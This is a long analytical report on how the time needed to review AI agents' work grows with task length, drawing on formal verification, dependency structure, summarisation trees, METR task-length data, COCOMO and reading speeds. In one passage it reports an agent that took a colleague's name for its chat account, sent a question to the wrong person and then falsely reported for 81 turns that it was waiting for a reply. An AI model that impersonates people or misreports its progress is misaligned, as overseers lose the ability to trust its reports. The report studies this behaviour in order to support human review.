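Suppose the agent delivers only code, and the reviewer must establish that it is correct with the rigour of a formal proof. Klein and colleagues found that the size of seL4's code grows in proportion to the size of its specification. If the time to write code is proportional to its size, and the effort to prove it correct grows with the square of the specification's size, the reviewer's effort grows with the square of task length. Suppose instead that the agent writes the proof, which would take a person time in proportion to the square of the statement's size. A reviewer who reads only the statement then spends time that grows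 with the square root of task length. The same data fit both cases. Ordinary reviewers do much less than prove code correct, so the first case is an extreme version of re-derivation.

### The option of redoing the task

The main objection to faster growth is that a reviewer can always redo the task and compare the results, which limits review time to roughly the task length.

Suppose a review takes 27% as long as a 6.7-hour task, roughly the average in one study of AI-made professional work, with no fixed start-up time. If review time grows as task length to the power of 1.5, a review takes half as long as the task at 23 hours and as long as the task at about 92 hours. With an exponent of 2, the two times are equal at 25 hours. With an exponent of 1.2, they are equal only at about 4,700 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work.

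The start-up cost changes these lengths. If the reviewer spent 30 minutes of the original review getting oriented, only the remaining 79 minutes grow with length, and with an exponent of 1.5 review time reaches the ceiling at a task length of about 175 hours instead of 92. Either way, review time could grow faster than task length over a more than tenfold range. Beyond the ceiling, the reviewer redoes the task, so review time grows in proportion to task length, at a ratio near 100%.

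*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* gives a reason to expect that reviewing difficult work will take as long as redoing it. Someone who does a task comes to understand it along the way, but a reviewer has to build that understanding separately and then check the agent's work against it. For deep reasoning, redoing the work may therefore be the quicker way to check it.

The ceiling on review time is higher for a reviewer who lacks the skill to do the task efficiently. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, but *Managing Verification Debt* describes how AI systems can take people outside their own field. A reviewer who would need three times as long as a specialist would spend 300% of the task's length redoing it. If review time again starts from 27% of task length at 6.7 hours, with no start-up time, and grows with an exponent of 1.5, it reaches 300% only for tasks of about 830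 hours.

### A second answer is not a verdict

But redoing open-ended work produces a second answer, which may not show whether the first was right. If an agent and an accountant reconcile the same ledgers and get the same balance, the balance is probably correct. If an agent and an analyst study which country a company should enter next, and one recommends Poland and the other Portugal, the analyst has learned little about the quality of the agent's report. Someone still has to understand both arguments and compare them.

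Even when a task has one right answer, the reviewer has more work to do if two attempts at it disagree. Suppose a person and an agent each get a long task wrong 20% of the time, independently, and never make the same mistake. Their answers will differ 36% of the time, and the reviewer then has to find where they diverge and which, if either, is right. If both relied on the same faulty source, they could instead agree on a wrong answer.

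Review time has a ceiling of 100% of task length only if the reviewer can use their own work in place of the agent's. A manager who redoes a market analysis can use the new version and discard the agent's, so if review would take longer than the task, that is a reason not to use the agent. The ceiling doesn't apply to a judge, a journal referee or a safety regulator, who must decide whether a particular piece of work is sound and can't substitute their own.

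Reaching such a verdict can cost much more than doing the task. Klein and colleagues estimate that formally verifying the seL4 kernel was about five times as expensive as traditional good-quality engineering of similar software. Writing a second kernel in the ordinary way would have been far cheaper, but would have shown much less about whether the first was correct.

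## How the links between steps set the growth of review time

A reviewer who re-derives a result spends much of the time on how its steps fit together. A reviewer who samples invoices spends almost none. The rival models therefore part first over links: how many a piece of work contains, and how long each takes to check. Counting steps and links separately gives

R = a + b·n + c·E

where n is the number of steps, E the number of dependencies between them and c the time to check one dependency, while a and b are still the start-up cost and the time per step. (Liang uses E for the number of decisions, which is n here.) Length is counted in steps for now.

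Each rival model is a special case. If every step has about the same number of links, E is proportional to n and review time grows linearly, as in Liang's model. In the sampling model, the reviewer inspects a fixed number of steps and ignores the links, so neither term grows. In the proof model, a computer checks the steps and the links, so the person spends only a, the time to read and confirm the statement. In the re-derivation model, E grows faster than n.

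The local elasticity of this formula is the average of the elasticities of its three parts, weighted by each part's share of the review time. The start-up time has an elasticity of 0, the steps have an elasticity of 1, and the links have the same elasticity as E. If links take up a third of the review time and grow with the square of n, and the start-up time is negligible, the overall elasticity is about 1.33.

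Suppose each step takes 3 minutes to review and each link 1 minute, with no start-up time, and the work doubles from 40 steps to 80. In a chain, each step depends only on the one before. In fully linked work, every step is linked to every other, so n steps have n(n − 1)/2 links. In the modular case, the steps come in fully linked groups of five, and the reviewer makes one interface check for each pair of groups.

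| Structure | Links, 40 steps | Review time | Links, 80 steps | Review time | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 39 | 159 minutes | 79 | 319 minutes | 1.0 |
| Modules of five | 108 | 228 minutes | 280 | 520 minutes | 1.2 |
| Fully linked | 780 | 900 minutes | 3,160 | 3,400 minutes | 1.9 |

The three reviewers work at the same speed and differ only in what they have to compare.

### When a long chain is cheap

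The growth of review time depends less on the number of links between steps than on what the reviewer needs to know to judge each one. Work is *locally checkable* if the reviewer can judge each step from that step and the few others it uses directly, and if the whole is right whenever every step is right. A running bank balance has this property. The reviewer can check line 5,000 by adding its transaction to the balance on line 4,999, without remembering any earlier lines.

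The 159-minute figure for the 40-step chain applies to that kind of chain. If the reviewer can judge each step only by going back through all the steps before it, step 40 needs 39 look-backs, step 39 needs 38, and so on, for a total of 780. The review then takes 900 minutes, as long as for the fully linked piece, although a diagram of the work would still show a chain with 39 arrows.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent whose run falls between these cases. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report follows from the one before, so a reviewer who compares neighbouring steps would approve all 81. A reviewer needs only one comparison to find the mistake,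 but it has to be between the message and the original instruction.

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was 67% of the run. If such gaps stay a constant share of the run, a reviewer has to go back further in longer work to trace a failure to its source. However, the study dates the failure to the moment the agent gives its final answer or the run stops, so an early fault produces a long gap almost by definition. An AI model annotated the runs, and most were short, with a median of 9 or 33 steps depending on the type. More encouragingly for reviewers, 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the end, though the agents mostly ignored it.

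Unmarked links add review time because the reviewer has to find them. If the reviewer of the chain doesn't know which steps depend on which and glances at every pair for five seconds, that adds 65 minutes for 40 steps and 263 for 80, and the exponent rises from 1.0 to about 1.4. A reviewer with a good memory or a search function would need less time, but a few dozen hidden links can still take longer to review than several hundred labelled ones.

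Showing the links between steps seems to help reviewers. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 people AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems, most with a planted error, and asked them to find the faulty step. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time, while those who saw a graph of linked steps succeeded 85.6% of the time. The graph group also took less time per problem on average, 57.9 seconds against 64.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The links may account for only part of the gain in accuracy, because the graph version also had coloured variables and showed one step at a time, and a text version with the same aids reached 80.6%. All the solutions had between four and seven steps, so the study can't show whether a graph lowers the exponent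 or only c.

The evidence for long agent runs comes from AI reviewers. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that the evidence for one decision by an agent is often scattered over messages, tool results and files. Their program gathers this evidence into a graph of related actions. The graph helped eight AI models find the decisions a user ought to check, and the evidence for them, in most of the settings tested. These results don't show whether people would finish sooner with the same graph.

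### Dividing the work into modules

Modules of five steps held the exponent to 1.2 in the example only because the work was short. The number of pairs of modules grows with the square of the length, and between 800 and 1,600 steps the exponent with five-step modules is 1.8. Review time grows more slowly if modules get larger as the work gets longer. If modules grow from 10 steps to 20 while the work grows from 500 steps to 4,000, review time goes from 4,975 minutes to 69,900, an exponent of about 1.3. With modules fixed at five steps, it goes from 7,450 minutes to 339,600. The module size that minimizes review time grows roughly with the cube root of the length, and with modules of that size the exponent tends towards 4/3.

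The number of interface checks grows in proportion to length, with an exponent of 1, only if the reviewer can skip most pairs of modules. The reviewer can do this if, for example, each module is known to use only three others. That is hard to establish, because one module may affect another without an explicit link between them, such as by changing a file that both read.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), the design paper for the operating system LionsOS, cites the quadratic growth of proof effort as a reason to build systems from small components with narrow interfaces and simple specifications. LionsOS runs on the verified seL4 kernel, which enforces the boundaries between components, so engineers can verify each one independently. In the worked example, a guarantee of this kind removes all the pair checks, so reviewing the modular piece takes 200 minutes at 40 steps and 400 at 80.

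The arrangement of the links also determines how much a reviewer must recheck after a late mistake. If 79 steps all rely on one definition, there are only 79 links, as in the chain, but the reviewer must recheck all 79 steps if the definition is wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes this problem in machine-checked proofs, where a subtle flaw in a definition, or a missing piece of machinery in a minor lemma, can force changes in every theorem that depends on it. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, reply capabilities, re-verification took around a person-year.

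### How fast links multiply in real systems

The re-derivation model needs E to grow faster than n. In real systems it sometimes does, but seldom by anything close to the square.

The usual tool for counting links is the *design structure matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each part of a system and a mark wherever one part depends on another. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* used these matrices to compare Linux with the Mozilla web browser and to follow Mozilla's structure over time. A chain produces a single diagonal line of marks, modular work produces blocks along the diagonal, and fully linked work fills half the table.

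Debian, an operating system assembled from thousands of software packages, became more modular as it grew. *Evolution of a Modular Software Network* (2011) found that new packages depended mainly on existing ones in the same module, and that the share of dependencies crossing module boundaries fell from release to release. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found different patterns in other collections. In NuGet, a collection for Microsoft's programming tools, dependencies grew exponentially while packages grew linearly. In Packagist and RubyGems, the collections for PHP and Ruby, packages grew exponentially and dependencies linearly.

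These are collections by many authors, and nobody reviews one as a single piece of work. But they show that the number of links per part can rise or fall as a collection grows.

Mathlib is the largest library of theorems and definitions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted 308,129 declarations (mostly theorems and definitions) and about 8.4 million dependencies between them. That is about 27 links per declaration, or 0.02% of the possible pairs, so mathematics in this form is far from fully linked.

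Two other findings are less encouraging for a human reviewer. Lean inserted 74.2% of the links automatically, and these don't appear in the source text. Also, 50.9% of the links join declarations whose names put them in different branches of the library, so the headings people chose are a poor guide to dependencies. But the median file uses only 1.6% of the material it imports, so a reviewer who knew which 1.6% would have little to look up. The count describes the library on one day in February 2026, so it gives no growth rate for E.

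### Summaries of summaries

Arranging the work as a tree can limit the links a person has to consider. Each reviewer sees only a small piece or a handful of summaries, so nobody has to hold the whole in mind. OpenAI researchers tried this with whole novels in 2021, when their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) at a time.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a program cut each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued in this way until one summary covered the book, usually after four rounds. People wrote or compared summaries for individual steps, and the researchers trained the model on these summaries and comparisons. Reading an entire book took over 12 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

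The saving came from judging only some of the points. A tree for one book has about 224 of them. Judging them all would take about 15 hours, longer than reading the book, if each took as long as a point at the lowest level, where reading a passage takes roughly 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it takes 1.5. The number of points is proportional to the number of passages, so the time for a full check grows in proportion to the book's length, an exponent of 1. A reviewer who follows a single branch from the final summary down to the original text judges four points, and a book ten times as long adds only about one more. Review time then grows logarithmically, as in the debate protocols, but in a debate an opponent chooses the branch. A reviewer who picks one at random will usually miss an error that is in only one passage.

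A reviewer who sees only summaries also loses information. Wu and colleagues asked people to judge each summary against the text it was made from, which might itself be a faulty summary, rather than against the book. Ratings for whole-book summaries were well below those for any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage.

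Some information is lost even when every summary is good. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of love or resentment spread across a novel. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a main theme. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end. An agent's project could likewise go wrong through forty small compromises that no progress report mentions.

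The loss of detail grows with length. Suppose each round of summarising preserves an important detail 90% of the time. The detail then has a 66% chance of surviving four rounds and a 59% chance of surviving five. A contradiction between an early and a late chapter is more likely to be lost, since both halves must survive until they reach the same summary. If each must get through three rounds, the chance that both survive is 53%. The low exponent for reviewing a tree of summaries therefore comes partly from a falling detection rate. Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when the summaries look contradictory or confusing. This would recover some of the lost detail, but it would not help with an omission that leaves no trace.

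### Does structure predict how long people take?

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which programmers read short pieces of code. Most formulas that researchers have proposed for scoring code complexity predict reading time badly. In an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, only one of 121 measures correlated with time, and its correlation was 0.11.

A newer score, *Cognitive Complexity*, does better. It adds a point for each interruption in the straight-line flow of code, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points when one sits inside another. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, combined existing experiments and found that the score had an average correlation of 0.54 with the time people took to understand a snippet, across nine studies and 327 snippets. The correlations in individual studies ranged from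 −0.03 to 0.94.

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in time, leaving most of it unexplained. It shows that more complex snippets tend to take longer, but not how fast time grows with complexity. The snippets were short, and most of the studies asked people to work out what the code does or answer questions about it. Only one study, with six snippets, asked people to find a bug. Complexity correlated only weakly with correct answers, at −0.13. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers may have made up for harder code by spending longer on it. Review time should rise in the same way when the reviewer holds to a fixed standard.

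Cognitive Complexity counts nested conditions, which are only one kind of link. The measure DepDegree is closer to E because it counts data dependencies between operations. Muñoz Barón and colleagues mention a brain-scanning study in which code snippets with a higher DepDegree were associated with signs of greater concentration, while the number of lines was the weakest predictor. That study had 16 participants and 12 snippets, too few to rely on.

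A piece of code also gets the same score whoever reads it. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how newcomers read unfamiliar code, points out that such measures depend only on the code, so they give a programmer the same score on the first reading as on the tenth. In the formula, c depends on the reviewer as well as the work. Someone who knows a codebase may need only seconds to check a link that takes a newcomer half an hour.

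### Where different kinds of work fall

The placements below rest on how each kind of work is put together. Timed reviews could overturn them.

| Kind of work | How its steps depend on each other | Likely growth of full review, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of records | Hardly at all, apart from totals and duplicates | Proportional; constant if a sample is enough |
| Spreadsheet | Through formulas that the program can display, often one formula copied many times | With the number of distinct formulas, so often slower than the number of cells |
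| Legal brief | Each citation stands alone; the argument links the sections | Proportional for citations, somewhat faster for the argument |
| Refactored code | Through shared functions, including callers outside the change | Proportional where tests cover old behaviour, faster where they don't |
| Research paper | Early choices about data and method affect every later result, and prose hides many of the links | Faster than proportional over some range |
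| Mathematical proof | Densely, but each line names or implies what it uses | Proportional if the proof is detailed, faster if it skips steps |

The number of links between steps is, by itself, a poor guide to how review time grows. A detailed proof may have more links per page than a research paper, but its author has to state what each line relies on, and a valid line stays valid whatever comes later. In a research paper, a decision on page 4 to drop incomplete records can change what the percentages on page 20 mean without making any sentence on either page look wrong.

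A reviewer of a legal brief can look up each cited case without reading the rest of the brief. A long contract is harder to review because a term defined on page 2 controls clauses throughout, and an exception in one clause may undo a promise in another. The number of checks still grows in proportion to length if every clause refers to a few definitions, but the growth is closer to the fully linked case if any clause might conflict with any other.

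Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, can belong at either end of the table. An agent that renames a function in 200 files has applied one rule throughout, as with the currency conversion copied across a spreadsheet, and the tests can confirm most of it. If an agent changes how the function handles missing data, each caller is worth checking separately, even if the change is three lines long.

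### Whether AI-made work is more modular

If agents divided their work more cleanly than people do, review time for AI-made work would grow more slowly than experience with human work suggests. The research on code doesn't settle whether agents divide their work more or less cleanly than people.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by an AI model from the same description. The AI versions were about half the size and had about half the branching. That should make a single function quicker to read, but the comparison doesn't cover the links between functions. Some of the code missing from the AI versions also served a purpose, and the study recommends that reviewers check for missing validation, among other things.

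Other findings point the opposite way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites a study that found such code "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. It also cites a comparison of software projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, which found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. *Microskill Architecture* (2026) cites studies in which newer models produced more tightly coupled code, some of it "modular in name only". That paper promotes a remedy for the problem and reports these results secondhand.

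*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), the broadest comparison of code in actual use, matched tens of thousands of samples of probably AI-written code with human code. Measures of structure, including how functions call one another, differed slightly or not at all. In Python, human-written classes were marginally more coupled, and in Java no measure of class design differed significantly. Developers had selected and edited this code before it reached the repositories, so it may no longer have the structure the models gave it. A reviewer who receives an agent's work directly sees it before that selection and editing.

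The same study found that changes involving AI touched fewer files but needed more follow-up edits over the next 90 days, mostly in a minority of cases. Late edits could mean that the first review missed some links, but they have many other possible causes. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), which proposes to follow AI-written code across releases, says that code's long-term maintainability is still not well understood. All of these comparisons are of code, so they don't show whether an agent's legal brief or research report is more tightly linked than a person's.

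## Hours of human work, size of output or number of steps as the measure of length

The formula for steps and links measured length in steps, but forecasts about AI agents use hours of human work, and reviewers usually think in pages or lines of code. The exponent depends on the unit, so two people can time the same reviews and correctly report different exponents.

Suppose that the size of the output, S, grows with the hours of work as L^γ, and that review time, apart from the start-up cost, grows with the size of the output as S^δ. (Both letters have a new meaning here.) Review time then grows with hours as

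L^(γ·δ)

The table shows what this implies for a task that takes ten times as many hours.

| γ | δ | Exponent in hours | Output grows | Review time grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 7.9 times | 22 times |

If the number of pages grows as hours of human work to the power γ, and review time grows as pages to the power δ, then review time grows as hours to the power γδ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, review time is proportional to pages but grows more slowly than hours. With γ = 0.67 and δ = 1.5, longer reports take more review time per page, but review still takes about a constant share of the hours, so people who describe the relationship in either way can both be right.

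Hours of work probably affect review time even when the amount of output is the same, which the rule ignores. A 20-page report that took 160 hours probably contains more reasoning per page than one that took 16, and so takes longer to review. If review time for a fixed number of pages grows as L^θ, the exponent in hours is γ·δ + θ. With γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and θ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if θ is left out.

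### Hours of human work

METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.3. Attempt times are roughly log-normal, with a few far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean predicted AI models' success better than the ordinary average did.

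Of the 169 tasks in the original set, 148 had human timings, and researchers estimated times for the other 21. Some machine-learning research tasks count as eight hours each because people had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could. A program scores every task, so the data contain no human review times.

In its January 2026 list of limitations, METR says that different timing conventions could shift its results by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average would add about 25% to task lengths. Such a shift affects the exponent only if it differs between short and long tasks, since a shift that is the same at every length changes only the coefficient b.

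Measured time overstates the work in short tasks because it includes reading the instructions. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this takes 5 minutes per task, tasks measured at 10 and 60 minutes contain 5 and 55 minutes of work. Review time proportional to the work would then rise elevenfold while measured length rises sixfold, giving an apparent exponent of 1.34. Start-up time in the review lowers the estimated exponent.

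METR's estimates of how long the longer tasks take people are probably too low, as Kwa and colleagues expect. METR ignores failed attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks succeeded. It ignores them because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as giving up to move on to better-paid tasks. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which covers other kinds of task, adjusts for failures where it has the data. For a set of computer-use tasks that people completed 72% of the time, it divides the recorded times by 0.72.

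Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings. METR argues that even errors that vary with task length would hardly affect its main trend, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. A study of review time would probably cover a much narrower range. If the longest tasks take 1.5 times as long as their labels and review time is proportional to true length, the apparent exponent of review time against labelled length is 1.04 over a 10,000-fold range but 1.18 over a tenfold one. Random errors in measured length, by contrast, usually lower the estimated exponent.

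### Whose hours?

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from a METR code repository, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A contractor took 81 minutes to repair a broken plotting step that a maintainer fixed in 5. A change to a statistical calculation took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed minor changes.

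The statistical change was therefore four times as long as the plotting repair in maintainers' hours, but 1.4 times as long in contractors' hours. If it took twice as long to review, the exponent relating review time to task length would be 0.5 in maintainers' hours and 2.1 in contractors' hours. Two tasks are too few to estimate an exponent, but the example shows how much it can depend on whose hours are used.

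The ratio of review time to task time also depends on whose task time is used. A 10-minute review of the plotting repair would equal 12% of the contractor's repair time and 200% of the maintainer's. METR says its task lengths are best understood as the time needed by someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody deciding whether to hand work to an agent should instead use the time needed by the person who would otherwise do it, which may be far shorter.

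METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and says that a typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. By that definition, entering 10,000 invoices is a short task repeated, so the data leave out the work best suited to review by sampling. If length instead means the total hours a person would need, the invoices are a very long task and the exponent can be close to zero. People who disagree about the exponent may only disagree about whether a large batch counts as one task.

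Hours are hardest to measure for the longest tasks, where the exponent matters most. METR describes its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people.

### Lines, words and claims

The pages of a finished report are easy to count, but if an agent did the work, nobody knows how many hours a person would have needed. However, a report can get longer without adding anything to check. Suppose a 10-page report takes 3 minutes a page to review, and a 100-page report contains 50 pages of standard text that the reviewer can skip. The two reviews take 30 and 150 minutes, so review time grows as the number of pages to the power 0.7. If only pages with new content are counted, the exponent is 1.

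Counting the claims in an output reduces the effect of padding on measured length, but it requires deciding what counts as one claim. "Revenue rose 4% because of exports" could be one claim or three (revenue rose, it rose by 4%, and exports caused the rise). Exponents for how review time grows with the number of claims are comparable between studies only if the studies split sentences into claims in the same way.

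The number of lines of code a task takes depends on the programming language. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a guide to estimating the cost of software, converts between lines and function points, a measure based on a program's inputs, outputs and files. One function point takes about 128 lines in C, 53 in Java and 6 in a spreadsheet. If a study measures length in lines, and its short tasks are in Java and its long ones in C, the long ones will seem about 2.4 times longer than they would in Java.

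The manual aims to measure the intellectual work that went into a program, so it leaves out commercial libraries and counts generated code by the instructions given to the generator. That rule suits a conventional code generator, which people trust to do the same thing every time. If an AI agent turns ten lines of instructions into 5,000 lines of code, ten may be a fair measure of the work of writing the instructions, but the reviewer still has to deal with 5,000.

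The size of the source material can also be a misleading measure of length. METR found that the length of a video hardly predicted how often AI models answered questions about it correctly, probably because each question refers to only a few points in the video, however long it is. The prices of freelance coding jobs didn't predict success either. These findings are about how hard the tasks are for AI, but a reviewer who checks one answer against three moments in a two-hour video can also skip most of it.

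### What COCOMO implies for code

For software, a long-established cost model gives an estimate of γ. COCOMO estimates effort in person-months from thousands of lines of code:

effort = 2.94 · size^x

where x is 0.91 plus one hundredth of the sum of five ratings, which cover how familiar the kind of project is, how flexible the requirements are, how well the team has dealt with design risks, how well people work together and how mature the development process is. The researchers calibrated the model on 161 projects. In the manual's example, an average large project has x = 1.15, so 100,000 lines take about 587 person-months. The same formula gives about 42 for 10,000 lines. Ten times as much code takes 14 times the effort.

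Solving the formula for code size gives code that grows as effort to the power 1/1.15, so γ is about 0.87. If review time is linear in lines of code (δ = 1), it grows as hours of work to the power 0.87, and a project with ten times the hours takes 7.4 times as long to review. If review time grows as lines to the power 1.5, it grows as hours to the power 1.3.

The result depends somewhat on the ratings. According to the table in the *COCOMO Quick Reference*, five average ratings add up to 18.97, which gives x = 1.10 and γ = 0.91. If all five are "very low", x is 1.23 and γ is 0.82. If all five are "very high", x is 0.97 and code grows slightly faster than effort.

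These figures come from whole projects, usually by teams. Part of the extra effort in a large project is probably coordination between people, which a person working alone doesn't need, so γ may be closer to 1 for the tasks people give to agents. The adjustment is small either way, so for code, choosing lines or hours as the measure of length cannot turn strongly superlinear growth into sublinear growth.

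For other work the gap can be much larger. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task. The workers estimated that the middle 80% of the tasks would take a person between half an hour and 25 hours. But the researchers told the models to write no more than 700 words, so the answers could hardly get longer as the hours increased, and γ was close to zero by design. A reviewer who spent the same time on each word would take about as long to review a 25-hour task as a half-hour one.

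### Steps in the log and steps in the argument

An agent's log lists every command, search and failed attempt, while the argument of the finished work contains only the steps that support the result. An agent might try 40 settings of a statistical model and report one, which adds 40 entries to the log but perhaps two steps to the argument (the chosen setting and the reason for it). The agent described earlier that waited 81 turns for a reply made a single mistake, but it added 81 entries to the log.

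Which count matters depends on what the reviewer is checking. For a reviewer judging whether a report is right, the steps of the argument matter. The 39 unreported settings may matter too if the agent picked the one with the most striking result. To check whether the agent deleted files or sent data to the wrong place, the reviewer has to search the log.

Log length is also a poor way to compare different agents or an agent with a person. METR says agents typically take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write code in one go. If a new model finishes the same task in half as many actions, a reviewer may still have to check an argument that is just as long.

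Mertens and colleagues propose that the number of dependent steps in a task grows as its duration raised to a power γ, but they don't measure γ. They estimate how quickly AI success falls as tasks get longer. In their model, that slope equals −γ/σ, where σ is the spread of the random differences in how far an AI gets before a fatal mistake. A gentle slope could mean that longer tasks add few dependent steps or that how far the AI gets varies widely. They present this model as one possible interpretation, and their results don't depend on it.

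### Reasoning traces and human decision time

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and the length of this *reasoning trace* is easy to record. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared trace length with the time people take. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models did the same task. Across 27,071 human decisions, with a median time of 11.4 seconds, a 1% longer trace was associated with a 0.09% to 0.28% longer decision time, depending on the model.

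The people and the models in the experiment did the same task separately, and nobody reviewed a trace. The human times therefore correspond to task length L, not review time R, so this is not an exponent for review time. If review took a constant share of human task time, its exponent would be 0.09 to 0.28 with length measured in trace tokens and 1 with length measured in hours of human work.

Even as measures of how human time rises with trace length, the figures are probably too low for some purposes. The human times include reading the posts and clicking, which may not vary much with difficulty. Individual decisions are noisy, and the correlation between trace length and human time is only 0.15 to 0.19. Comparing groups of decisions gives a steeper relation for some models. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer, while traces were 51% longer for Gemini 2.5 Pro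 and 306% longer for Qwen 3.5 9B. These increases imply elasticities of human time with respect to trace length of about 0.66 and 0.19.

The posts had a common format, so the experiment varied how hard the choice was, not how much there was to read. It can't show what happens when a task grows from 4 hours to 160. But it suggests that trace length could help predict which kinds of decisions will take people longer, since the correlation rises to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averages over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Some critics think models have merely learned in training to write more about problems that look hard. Davidson replies that this wouldn't make trace length less informative about difficulty.

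### A short proof, a long report and a three-line fix

The three measures differ most when the effort went into finding something, or when the output comes mostly from a template. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Work | Hours by hand | Output | Steps in the argument | Review time | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that took months to find | 400 | 1 page | 25 | 6 hours | 1.5% |
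| Report produced from a template | 10 | 80 pages | 60 separate entries | 2 hours | 20% |
| Bug fix after days of debugging | 24 | 3 lines | 4 | 1 hour | 4% |

The one-page proof takes three times as long to review as the 80-page report, so comparing the two gives an exponent of 0.3 if length is measured in hours of human work and −0.25 if it is measured in pages. Neither exponent describes how review time grows for any kind of work.

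Most of the 400 hours behind the proof went into failed approaches. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat them, so another 400 hours of searching might add nothing to the review time. The same is true of the debugging if the agent supplies a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Without such a test, the reviewer may have to reproduce the fault and rule out other causes, which could take much of the original 24 hours.

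### Which measure to use

Hours of human work suit decisions about delegation, because the review ratio and forecasts of what agents will be able to do are both measured in hours. But nobody does the delegated task by hand, so somebody has to estimate the hours or pay a second person to do the task. Most workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues saw the AI's answers before they estimated how long the task would take, which may have influenced their estimates.

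Output size is better for planning a particular review. A manager with a finished 60-page audit can estimate the review time from the minutes per page in earlier audits of the same kind, provided the agent hasn't changed how much standard text it includes. The steps and links of the argument are the right units for deciding between the rival models, because the models' predictions about them differ. Counting them takes judgment and may take up much of the review.

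Existing records of review time mostly give length in documents, words or lines of code, so they help estimate δ, the exponent relating review time to output size. Converting δ to an exponent in hours of work also requires γ, the exponent relating output size to hours of work. For code, γ is about 0.87 if COCOMO's average large project is a fair guide. Nobody seems to have measured it for legal briefs or research reports.

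## Measured reading rates in legal document review and manuscript peer review

Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence and researchers who referee journal articles both review text as part of their work. Figures on how long this takes them give a first idea of how review time grows with the amount of text. Reading speed sets a minimum review time for anyone who reads all of it.

### The time it takes just to read

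Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most adults between 175 and 300. The estimate covers reading for comprehension or pleasure, not proofreading or studying for facts, so checking is probably slower. Brysbaert also reports that Carver, a reading researcher, put the pace at 200 words a minute for learning a text and 138 for memorising it.

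At 500 words to a page, roughly a full page of single-spaced text, these speeds give the following times.

| Pace | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words a minute (fast reader) | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 238 (average) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| 200 (to learn) | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours | 42 hours |
| 175 (slow reader) | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours | 48 hours |
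| 138 (to memorise) | 36 minutes | 6 hours | 60 hours |

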